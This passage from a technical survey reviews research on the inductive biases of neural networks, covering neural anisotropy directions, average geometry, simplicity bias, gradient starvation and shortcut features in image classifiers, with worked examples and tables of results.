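Here $w$ is Gaussian noise perpendicular to $v$, with a standard deviation of 3 in each direction. The sign of $v \cdot x$ always equals the label, so a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. The directions $v$ were wave patterns of different frequencies, with 10,000 training images for each. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, learned the task for every wave, but four convolutional networks (LeNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) learned it for only some. All but LeNet reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, so on the waves they didn't learn, these networks fitted the training data but failed to generalise. The paper's *Supplementary material* (2020) repeats the test with random directions, where ResNet-18 classified only about 52% to 56% of new images correctly.

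The difference in difficulty between waves must come from the architecture, since neither the covariance nor spectral bias explains it. The variance is 1 along $v$ and 9 in every other direction, whichever wave $v$ is, so the datasets are rotated copies of one another. The target is always a linear function with the same slope, so its function frequency doesn't change either.

Pooling layers are a major cause of the poor generalisation. A pooling layer replaces each group of neighbouring values with their average or maximum. For example, averaging neighbouring pairs turns 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros but leaves a constant pattern unchanged. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, the networks performed about equally well at all image frequencies. Removing pooling increases a network's capacity, so excess capacity alone cannot have caused the poor generalisation.

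Pooling can do harm in two ways. It outputs fewer values than it receives, so several image frequencies are combined in the same output value, where noise from one can obscure the signal from another. Even when no information is lost, pooling can slow training by weakening the signal. Earlier layers could amplify the signal, but noise at the frequencies that pooling weakens least gives the loss high curvature, which limits the step size just as the largest variance does in linear regression.

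### Neural anisotropy directions

An architecture need not rank its preferred directions by frequency, though waves were a convenient choice of directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define an architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) as a set of perpendicular directions that span the input space, ordered by how readily the network separates data along them. Training on each direction in turn would take far too long, so they estimate the NADs from untrained networks.

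Take two inputs that have opposite labels and differ by a small step $v$. To separate them, the network's output must change along $v$. The change is approximately $v \cdot \nabla_x f(x)$, where the input gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ lists the rates at which the output changes with each input. Averaged over random initial weights, the square of this change is

$$v^\top\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\right] v$$

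If this average is 0.001, at most one random network in a thousand has an output that changes by 1 or more along $v$. Gradient descent also tends to start slowly in such a direction. The eigenvectors of the matrix in the middle, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, therefore estimate the NADs.

The method draws many sets of initial weights, measures each network's input gradient at one arbitrary point, and finds the principal components of these gradients. It needs no training data. The gradients must be measured over a large step in the input, because exact derivatives gave no meaningful results. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that exact derivatives reflect too much fine local detail, but leave the question open.

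When the classification test was repeated along these directions, accuracy fell steadily from the first NADs to the last. The fall was steepest for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the best of the four networks on ordinary photographs. The leading NADs of ResNet-18 each combine many separate image frequencies, so its directional bias is not simply "low frequencies first". For logistic regression and for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the *Supplementary material* proves that all the eigenvalues are equal, so these models have no directional bias.

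The neural tangent kernel gives a similar ranking. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) proves that, for isotropic Gaussian inputs, a linear target $u \cdot x$ aligns well with the kernel if small changes to the weights strongly affect the output's average slope along $u$. The lower the alignment, the harder the direction was for convolutional networks to learn. But the kernel predicted their accuracy poorly. The networks did much better on these tasks than models with the kernel frozen at its initial value, but much worse on tasks built from the kernel's eigenfunctions.

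### Photographs and sample size

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 show that the NADs also matter for real images. In the first, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues slightly altered every training image along a pair of neighbouring NADs so that the alteration revealed the class, then tested the trained ResNet-18 on unaltered images. When the alteration lay along the first NADs, test accuracy was very low because the network had learned the alteration and ignored most of the image. When it lay along the last NADs, the network learned almost as if the images had not been altered.

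In the second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote each image as a combination of NADs and reversed the order of the coefficients. This only rotates the data, so it keeps all the information and the same set of variances. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower. Photographs therefore seem to suit these architectures partly because the useful features of photographs lie along directions that the architectures are biased towards. They suggest that this match arose because researchers spent years choosing designs that scored well on photographs.

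A network can learn a boundary even in a poor direction if it has enough training images. The *Supplementary material* varies the number of artificial training images from 100 to 100,000. Directions late in the order required more images, but with enough of them ResNet-18 classified new images perfectly in every direction. The failures described so far therefore depend on the sample size.

### Features that hold a boundary in place

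The training data also determine where a boundary lies. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured this using margins, the distance an input must move in chosen directions before the network changes its answer. They first trained a multilayer perceptron (a plain fully connected network) on 100-dimensional data in which only one direction distinguished the classes. The median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 across the other 99 together, so the network's answer depended mostly on the useful direction and very little on the rest.

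Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low image frequencies and large ones at high image frequencies. Swapping the low and high frequencies in the training data largely swapped the margins too, which suggests that the pattern was not mainly an effect of the architecture. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even across frequencies, which suggests that the networks use fine detail as well as coarse shapes.

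A network trained on smoothed CIFAR-10 images, with the high frequencies removed, hardly reacted to high frequencies, yet its accuracy on the original photographs was only about 3 percentage points lower than usual. A network trained on the original photographs classified only 27% of the smoothed ones correctly, because it had boundaries along high-frequency directions and smoothing pushed images across them. Those boundaries disappeared after a few more passes of training on smoothed images, so a boundary lasts only as long as the training data contain the feature that supports it.

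The size of a feature matters even for a perceptron, which has no preferred directions. In another artificial dataset, similar to the slab data of Shah and colleagues, the classes alternated in twelve slabs, 10 units apart, along one coordinate. A single flat boundary could separate the classes along the other coordinate, but they lay very close together. When this second feature was smaller than 0.2, the perceptron used the slabs and almost ignored the simpler feature. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the flat boundary. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, so it could not reveal the switch.

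### Two circles on a plane

The boundary a network learns therefore depends on both the data and the architecture. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, combined the two in one account that also covers curved boundaries. In their opening example, two classes form concentric circles on a plane in a high-dimensional input space, and the directions outside the plane contain only noise. A perceptron with one sufficiently wide hidden layer learns the circular boundary however the plane is oriented, but ResNet-18, a much larger network, seldom learns it when the orientation is random.

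ResNet-18 learns a circular boundary only if both axes of the circle's plane are favourable, meaning that the network is sensitive to them. In a dataset with two favourable axes, it learned a circular boundary from every random start. In another dataset, Movahedi and colleagues kept the first axis and replaced the second with an unfavourable one. The network then did not learn the signal along the second axis, reduced its training loss by using noise from other directions, and failed on new data.

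### Average geometry

To measure sensitivity, Movahedi and colleagues average the outer product of the input gradient with itself, as in the calculation of NADs, but over random inputs as well as random weights. They call the result the average geometry:

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,x}\!\left[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\right]$$

For any unit vector $u$, the number $u^\top G u$ is the mean squared slope of an untrained network's output along $u$. The matrix $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ describes the data. If the inputs have mean zero, $S$ is the covariance Σ times the number of examples, so the two have the same principal components.

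One of their examples is small enough to work through. A convolution with two weights slides over three inputs, and a pooling layer averages its two outputs:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\left[\theta_1 x_1 + (\theta_1+\theta_2)\,x_2 + \theta_2 x_3\right]$$

If the weights are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, then

$$G \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

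This matrix has eigenvalue 3 along $(1, 2, 1)$, eigenvalue 1 along $(-1, 0, 1)$ and eigenvalue 0 along $(1, -1, 1)$. Moving the input along $(1, -1, 1)$ changes the output by $\tfrac12(\theta_1 - \theta_1 - \theta_2 + \theta_2) = 0$, whatever the weights are, so training cannot produce a boundary across that direction. In larger networks the smallest eigenvalues are usually tiny but not zero, so the network can learn boundaries across the corresponding directions, but only slowly.

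For ReLU perceptrons of any depth, Movahedi and colleagues proved that $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so all directions start out equal. The same holds for convolutional networks with neither pooling nor skip connections. This agrees with the earlier finding that removing pooling evened out performance across directions.

### Why early change follows GSG

Early in training, the average geometry of a perceptron changes in proportion to $S$. In other architectures, it changes roughly in proportion to the product $GSG$. A linear model shows where the product comes from. Let the output be $w \cdot x$, where the slopes are $w = M\theta$ for some fixed matrix $M$ that represents the architecture. If the initial weights are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then $G = \sigma^2 MM^\top$. Under gradient flow on half the summed squared error, the slopes change as

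$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -MM^\top\,(Sw - c), \qquad c = \sum_i y_i x_i$$

Since $G$ is the average of $ww^\top$, its rate of change at the start is

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, GSG$$

One factor of $G$ appears because gradient descent can change the slopes only in ways that the architecture allows. The other appears because the starting slopes are already largest along the directions with the largest eigenvalues in $G$. For plain linear regression, $M$ is the identity and the product reduces to a multiple of $S$. If a direction is an eigenvector of both $G$ and $S$, with eigenvalues $g$ and $s$, its eigenvalue in the product is $g^2 s$. If the architecture is ten times less sensitive to one direction than to another, as measured by $g$, the first direction therefore needs a hundred times the variance to have the same eigenvalue in the product.

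The labels affect this first step only through $c$, and their effect averages to zero because the initial slopes are equally likely to be positive or negative. Movahedi and colleagues proved the same independence from the labels for any network with a random, mean-zero linear output layer trained on the squared error.

The minus sign means that the first step of training shrinks the untrained network's random output, which is an error, and shrinks it fastest along the directions that $GSG$ favours. The theorems therefore describe how training removes the initial random function, not how it builds a boundary. Movahedi and colleagues compare matrices by the absolute value of their correlation, which discards the sign. The table separates what they proved from what they conjecture.

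| Claim | Networks | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ changes in proportion to $S$ | ReLU perceptron with one hidden layer, in the limit of many neurons and inputs | Initialisation | Proved |
| $G$ changes in proportion to $GSG$ | Linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and pooling, in the limit of large width | Initialisation | Proved |
| The change in $G$ correlates strongly with $GSG$ | Any architecture | Start of training | Conjectured |
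| $G$ changes only within the leading directions of $GSG$ | Any architecture | All of training | Conjectured |

The last claim is the geometric invariance hypothesis. If it is true, an architecture's untrained networks already show which directions its decision boundaries can cross.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Movahedi and colleagues checked both theorems on a version of CIFAR-10 with two classes, animals and everything else. For the convolutional network, the correlation between the initial change and $GSG$ was above 0.99. For perceptrons with up to 32 hidden neurons, the correlation with $S$ was only about 0.60 to 0.66, so networks of that size were still far from the theorem's limit.

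They then tracked $G$ during training in a perceptron, LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Early in training, the correlation between $G$ and the initial $GSG$ rose well above the 0.02 expected for random matrices. In every network except the perceptron, $G$ also correlated clearly more with $GSG$ than with $S$. The pattern persisted with random labels, in an experiment that used VGG-11 instead of the transformer.

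This supports the conjecture about early training, though the mechanism differs somewhat from the one the theorems suggest. In the linear model, shrinking $G$ along $GSG$ makes the two matrices less alike, so the rise in correlation probably comes from the slopes that the network develops next, as it starts to fit the labels, a stage that the theorems do not cover.

To test the hypothesis over longer training, Movahedi and colleagues generated Gaussian inputs whose covariance was proportional to $G$ and gave them random labels. For comparison, they reversed the order of $G$'s eigenvalues, which put most of the variance where the network was least sensitive. The average geometry changed much less on the reversed data. ResNet-18 learned to fit the reversed data when the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 examples, but the larger sets also meant more training steps. When the number of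 steps was held constant, the network again had difficulty fitting the data. "Invariance" therefore means that the geometry changes very slowly, and a network can overcome this limit if its weights move far enough from their initial values.

### Linear, quadratic and sinusoidal labels

The main test of generalisation used CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial labels. Each labelling depended on the image's position along a single direction $u$, with an offset $b$:

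- Linear: the sign of $x \cdot u + b$.
- Quadratic: the sign of $(x \cdot u)^2 + b$.
- Sinusoidal: the sign of $\sin(\bar{x} \cdot u) + b$, where $\bar{x}$ is the image with its pixel values standardised.

Movahedi and colleagues chose $u$ from the eigenvectors of $GSG$, going from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and trained LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer to 100% training accuracy in every case. Test accuracy fell as the eigenvalue shrank, and it fell sooner for the more complex labels. A curved boundary therefore has to lie along a direction with a larger eigenvalue than a flat one does for the network to generalise equally well. They attribute the earlier drop to simplicity bias.

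A network can reach 100% training accuracy without finding $u$ because it can use noise to tell the training examples apart. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, two independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. A flexible network can therefore use one example's noise to adjust its output there with little effect on the others. It does this most easily along the directions to which it is already sensitive. A new example has new noise, so memorising the training noise does not help classify it. As the training set grows, there is more to memorise, while the shared feature stays the same. This is probably why ResNet-18 eventually learned every direction in the earlier experiments.

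However, label noise seriously confounds the photograph test. Movahedi and colleagues added noise to the pixels before computing the labels. The noise had a fifth of the pixel variance in each colour channel and was equally strong in every direction, but the photographs vary very little along most directions. Suppose that the variance along $u$ is 1% of the average pixel variance. The noise along $u$ then has twenty times the variance of the signal, and with an offset of zero, even a classifier that knew $u$ exactly would match only about 57% of the linear labels. Label noise must therefore cause some of the fall in accuracy. The test also didn't include a perceptron, which would have shown how much of the fall the data covariance explains on its own.

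A second experiment avoided both problems. It used artificial data with roughly equal variance in all directions, so any differences in generalisation between directions had to come from $G$. The perceptron generalised about equally well in every direction. For all three kinds of label, LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer generalised worse as $G$'s eigenvalue along $u$ fell. This is the strongest evidence that the architecture limits which boundaries a network learns from a given amount of data.

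Overparameterisation and the choice of learning rate do not explain this preference. LeNet showed the same preference when it had about as many training examples as parameters. ResNet-18 kept its preference for favourable directions at learning rates from 0.001 to 1, although its overall accuracy varied and was lowest at the smallest rate.

### When a network prefers the more complex feature

Simplicity bias, for which the next section gives the main evidence, predicts that a network will use a linear feature rather than a nonlinear one when both are available. Movahedi and colleagues tested this by training networks on data that either feature alone was enough to classify. The linear feature shifted each example one way or the other along a direction $u_1$, depending on its class. The nonlinear feature placed each example on one of two concentric circles, also depending on its class, in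 a separate plane whose axes were favourable directions. The researchers then tested the trained networks on each feature separately.

When $u_1$ was a favourable direction, the networks relied entirely on the linear feature and classified the circles no better than chance. As $u_1$ was moved to directions with smaller eigenvalues in $G$, the networks relied more on the circles. Simplicity bias therefore held when both features lay along comparable directions, but failed when the linear feature lay along a sufficiently less favourable direction than the circles.

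Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, had already found this with photographs. They divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and gave each photograph a fourth channel, next to red, green and blue, containing an artificial image. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly using this channel alone. A perceptron always used the artificial channel. LeNet and ResNet-18 used it when the direction that separated the groups was among their first NADs. When that direction came late in the order, they used the photographs, although these require a far more complicated boundary and gave lower test accuracy. The convolutional networks seemed to use only the photographs or only the artificial channel, and switched suddenly as the direction changed. The change was gradual in the circle experiment, and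 neither study explains the difference.

The slab experiment showed that perceptrons can also prefer a complex feature, but in that experiment the simple feature had to be small. Rotating the simple feature is enough to make a convolutional network prefer the complex one. By the usual measures, such as the number of straight pieces in the boundary, a linear function is equally simple in every direction. To predict what a network learns, a measure of simplicity must therefore take the architecture into account.

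### Selecting data by geometry

If a network barely responds to changes along some directions, removing those directions from the data should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Movahedi and colleagues found directions along which the two-class CIFAR images varied a lot but $G$ was small, and removed them from the training and test images. Accuracy fell less than when they removed random directions that accounted for the same variance. High variance alone is therefore a poor guide to which directions matter for accuracy.

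They also scored each whole image $x$, rescaled to length 1, by $x^\top G x$, which is high if the image lies mostly along favourable directions. They removed the lowest-scoring images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 training set and compared this with removing images at random. The table gives the resulting test accuracies.

| Network | Half removed at random | Half removed by score | 90% removed at random | 90% removed by score |
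|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 56.6% | 58.5% | 45.1% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.8% | 73.2% | 52.4% | 54.4% |
| Vision transformer | 51.5% | 52.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% |

The gains are consistent but never exceed about 2 percentage points. The score doesn't measure whether an image's favourable features help to distinguish the classes, or whether the image contains something rare that the remaining data lack. Random removal is also a weak baseline, so the experiment doesn't show that the score is useful compared with other data selection methods.

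### Normalisation, scale and initial weights

For the experiments on photographs, Movahedi and colleagues left out normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values and are standard in ResNet-18 and vision transformers. These layers make the architecture term $G$ depend on the data, so it no longer separates cleanly from the data term $S$. In a simple convolutional network with batch normalisation, for example, the variance of each image patch affects how strongly the network responds to it. The researchers also found the normalised version of $G$ difficult to compute. Networks used in practice may therefore have different preferred directions from the ones measured here.

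The artificial labels also limit these findings because they depend on one direction at a time. Classes of real photographs differ along many directions, so a network that misses one can usually rely on others. The experiments that altered or rotated real photographs suggest that directional preferences still matter there, but they do not show how much accuracy an ordinary classifier loses. All the training experiments on these preferences used small images, and Movahedi and colleagues make no claims about large datasets or foundation models.

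$G$ describes an architecture together with its usual random initial weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) compares architectures whose initial weights come from meta-learning, which tunes them so that a network learns a family of tasks easily. Meta-learning reduced the differences between architectures and sometimes removed them. Some apparent limits of an architecture may therefore come from starting with random weights. Pretrained networks do not start from random weights either, so the $G$ of an untrained network may be a poor guide to what they can learn next.

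## Why do networks rely on simple features when better ones are available?

When a simple and a complex feature both predict the label, trained networks often use only the simple one, even if it is less reliable. Shah and colleagues tested this with their slab data. A flat boundary is enough to separate the classes along one linear coordinate, while the other 49 coordinates have five slabs each. A random rotation then spreads every feature over all the inputs. Shah and colleagues also made images by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing 0 with cars in one class and 1 with trucks in the other, so either half was enough to identify the class.

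One way to find out which feature a trained network uses is to shuffle one feature among the test examples and leave the others in place. Shuffling keeps the feature's overall distribution but breaks its link with the label. The network's accuracy falls to chance if it relies on that feature alone and stays the same if it ignores the feature.

On the slab data, shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab coordinates at once made no difference, even with 249 of them. The networks didn't become less confident either, although the slabs now often contradicted the linear coordinate. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. On the combined images, four standard convolutional networks used only the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs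 alone.

The bias can also lower accuracy on new data from the same source as the training set. Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate unreliable by placing a tenth of the examples at random inside the gap between the classes, so this coordinate alone could classify at most 95% correctly. The other coordinates had seven slabs each and were perfectly reliable. Networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with it reached 94% to 95%, and the shuffling test showed that they ignored the slabs. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not improve their accuracy. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks must have memorised most of the ambiguous examples instead of using the slabs.

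Relying on one feature also makes a network easy to fool. A classifier that averaged all 50 features would give the wrong answer only if many of them changed at once. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small alteration that would make the trained networks misclassify most inputs, and over 99% of the alteration they found was to the simplest feature.

### Rival measures of simplicity

Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary, which works only if the features are known in advance. Morwani and colleagues use a measure that applies to any trained network. They call a network simple if its predictions depend on only a few directions in the input space. To test a set of directions, they combine two inputs, taking the first's position along those directions and the second's position along all the others. If the network nearly always puts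 the mixture in the same class as the first input, its predictions barely depend on the other directions. They then train a new network on those other directions alone to check whether they contain useful features.

Morwani and colleagues applied this test to the 2,048 features that a pretrained ResNet-50 computes from a photograph, training a one-hidden-layer network on them. The datasets included Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and Waterbirds, which shows water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds.

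| Dataset | Directions used | Predictions changed by swapping the rest | Accuracy | Accuracy of a new network on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 12% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 7% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

The ten-class result is the weakest, because the new network lost almost 8 percentage points. In the other cases, the original network did not use directions that would have worked nearly as well. The inputs are features that a deep network has already extracted, so the results do not show that predictions depend on only a few directions in pixel space.

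A third measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write down a rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by training a network on more and more examples and adding up the extra loss on new examples until the network has converged. A rule is therefore simple if the network can learn it from a few examples. Unlike a count of straight pieces, this estimate depends on the architecture. This matters because rotating a linear feature can make a convolutional network ignore it, though the number of pieces stays the same. A fourth measure is function frequency, which is used to define spectral bias.

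These measures can rank the same two features differently. Suppose the classes alternate in seven slabs along one coordinate. A second feature depends on two other coordinates, with one class where their signs agree and the other where they differ. The slabs are simpler by the number of directions, because they involve one and the sign pattern involves two. But the sign pattern is simpler by the number of straight pieces, because two crossing lines separate its classes, while the slabs have six pieces.

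The number of pieces can also conflict with function frequency as a measure of simplicity. A flat boundary has only one piece, but the network's output needs high frequencies to rise steeply across a narrow gap between the classes. In the experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues with twelve widely spaced slabs, the perceptron used the slabs when the gap at the flat boundary was very small, as predicted by function frequency but not by the number of pieces.

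### Gradient starvation

Networks may rely on simple features because they stop learning new features once they can classify the training examples without them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this and studied it using a dataset in which every example of a class contains one feature and only some also contain a second. The common feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

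The effect follows from the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. Let the labels be 1 and −1, and let $m$ be the network's output on an example multiplied by the correct label, so that a large $m$ means a confident correct answer. The example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The logistic loss scales each example's gradient by $1/(1 + e^m)$, where $m$ is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when $m$ is near zero, and 0.0067 when $m = 5$. Once a simple feature has raised an example's margin to 5, that example contributes about 75 times less to learning any other feature than it did at the start.

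*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) illustrated this with two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate them, a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Moving the crescents slightly apart opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through. The network then relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

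They also proved a version of the effect in the kernel regime, for two features that occur together in some examples. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the fully trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes that the overlap is small and that the loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Starvation explains why a network neglects other features after it has learned one, but not why it learns the simple feature first. For that to happen, the simple feature must grow faster than the others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) derives both the faster growth and the later neglect for a two-layer ReLU network, without assuming that its kernel stays fixed during training.

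### XOR with a linear spurious feature

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, each input consists of $d$ numbers that are 1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, so it is 1 when they differ. The third number, $x_3$, is a spurious feature that equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

The spurious feature has an early advantage because $x_3$ is correlated with the label on its own, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ are informative only in combination. From the first steps, the gradient pushes the weights on $x_3$ in a consistent direction. Its push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms. Both sets of weights then grow exponentially, but the spurious ones are already much larger.

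Gradient starvation then almost stops the XOR weights from growing, because the gradients from examples where $x_3$ agrees with the label shrink as $m$ grows on those examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network trained for as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature classifies almost entirely by $x_3$. Its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where $x_3$ agrees with the label and 0% on the rest.

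The proof requires the share λ of conflicting examples to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the dimension d grows. If λ stays fixed, the paper's simulations and an idealised calculation for one neuron suggest that the network eventually learns XOR too. In the calculation, the spurious weights stop growing when the many small gradients from agreeing examples balance the few large ones from conflicting examples. Both groups still push the XOR weights in the right direction, with a combined strength of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with 0.5 at the start. This is 0.18 if 10% of the examples conflict and 0.02 if 1% do. A few counterexamples can therefore end the network's reliance on a spurious feature, but this takes longer when they are rarer.

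The network does not unlearn the spurious feature even after it starts learning the better one. In the simulations with 100 input dimensions, some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept responding to the spurious feature $x_3$.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied two-layer networks that start from very small weights. They proved that early in training, the neurons that matter gather around a few directions, which are determined by the data and do not increase in number with a wider hidden layer. On data with an XOR pattern, the simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training, under an assumption about convergence that they checked by experiment. They therefore suggest that features from midway through training may transfer better to new tasks, and their experiments on paired MNIST and CIFAR-10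 images support this.

### Preferences before training

A network's bias towards simple functions may also exist before training, because random weights produce some functions more often than others. A single neuron with two inputs shows this. Its output is the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, where the inputs are 1 or −1 and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same bell curve. If $|b|$ is larger than $|w_1| + |w_2|$, the output is constant. If $|w_1|$ is larger than $|w_2| + |b|$, the output copies or reverses $x_1$, and the same holds for $w_2$ and $x_2$. Otherwise, the output is a logical AND or OR of the inputs or their opposites.

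Each of the six simplest functions (the two constants, the two copies and the two reversals) comes up in 10.8% of random draws. Each of the eight AND and OR functions comes up in 4.4%. Suppose the training set contains only the input (1, 1) with label 1 and the input (−1, −1) with label −1. Copying $x_1$, copying $x_2$, AND and OR all fit these two examples. Among the random neurons that fit, 71% copy a single input, even though none of them has been trained.

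According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025), Valle-Pérez and colleagues showed in 2018 that the map from a deep network's parameters to the function it computes favours low-complexity functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025) call this preference an inbuilt Occam's razor. Teney and colleagues (2024) trace it to the architecture, above all the activation function.

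A network found by random search that fits the training set should also prefer simple features if the preference comes from the architecture, but not if it comes from gradient starvation.

Experiments that change one factor at a time show that neither explanation is enough alone. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. This penalty keeps $m$ from growing large, so examples that the network already classifies correctly still contribute to the gradient. On the separated crescents, the same architecture then learned the curved boundary. A preference in random networks cannot explain that change, because the penalty does not affect the initial network. Starvation, however, does not explain why Ramasinghe and colleagues found that networks that started with high-frequency outputs ended with more erratic functions under ordinary training.

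The explanations may apply to different stages of training. The architecture and initial weights influence which feature grows fastest, and gradient starvation then holds back the others. Consistent with this, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two image features predicted the label equally well, networks usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could more easily read from the untrained network.

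### Simple features in internal representations

Starvation requires features to compete to predict the same label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. Their fully connected network received 32 binary inputs. One output had to match a single input, and the other had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (a parity function). The network learned both tasks perfectly.

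The easy feature still accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share even grew while the network was learning the hard feature, long after the network had solved the easy task. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the layer's top two principal components, the network was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, which required at least four components. Anyone who inspects only the leading components of a trained network could therefore miss features that it uses.

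The easy feature had an advantage from the start, since a linear classifier could read it from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. To test whether learning order also mattered, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, so part of the layer's variance may encode intermediate steps instead of the final answer. The gap disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every combination of the four relevant inputs. Learning order and the variety of ways to compute the hard feature therefore seem to explain the gap together.

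The easy feature's dominance may also make the hard feature more difficult to use. The hard feature lies along low-variance directions in the hidden layer, and linear models learn faster along high-variance directions, an effect called principal-component bias. A new output layer trained on the hidden activations would therefore learn tasks that depend on the easy feature sooner than tasks that depend on the hard one.

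How strongly a network represents a feature depends on the architecture, task and training method as well as the feature's complexity. In image experiments, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while residual networks represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour first. When the task involved comparing several objects, the residual networks also favoured colour. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, networks trained to convergence with Adam slightly favoured the hard feature.

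### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, connect simplicity with variance by distinguishing a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature gives the right label on its own, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made features less available by shrinking them, which reduces their variance in the input, and by passing them through random nonlinear layers, which makes them more complex to recover.

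In their main experiments, Hermann and colleagues used two features in a 100-dimensional input, each along its own random direction. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time. The other feature, a potential shortcut, was never more reliable than the core feature but could be much larger. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would give the shortcut some weight. They therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did.

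When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. If the difference in size was great enough, they relied on the larger one even when it was less predictive. In a test with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplitude of the core feature, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce a clear bias.

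The result for linear models is consistent with principal-component bias, because that bias concerns the order in which they learn features, with large ones first. In these datasets, the classes overlap and there are many more examples than dimensions, so a linear model has one best fit. Rescaling a feature just rescales its weight in the opposite direction. With enough training, the model reaches the best fit whichever feature it learned first. A network with a hidden layer can fit the data in many ways, so the features it learns first can have a lasting effect.

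Hermann and colleagues also analysed the NTK of a two-layer network. For each feature, let $a$ be its amplitude and $\mu$ the distance of each class average from zero before scaling, which increases with predictivity. According to their theorem, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplitudes, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the one with the larger product $a\mu$. A ReLU network would therefore be more sensitive to a feature that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time if the first feature's amplitude is more than about 1.24 times as large. The calculation approximates the kernel by a quadratic and assumes that the data vary little within each class. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about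 its size.

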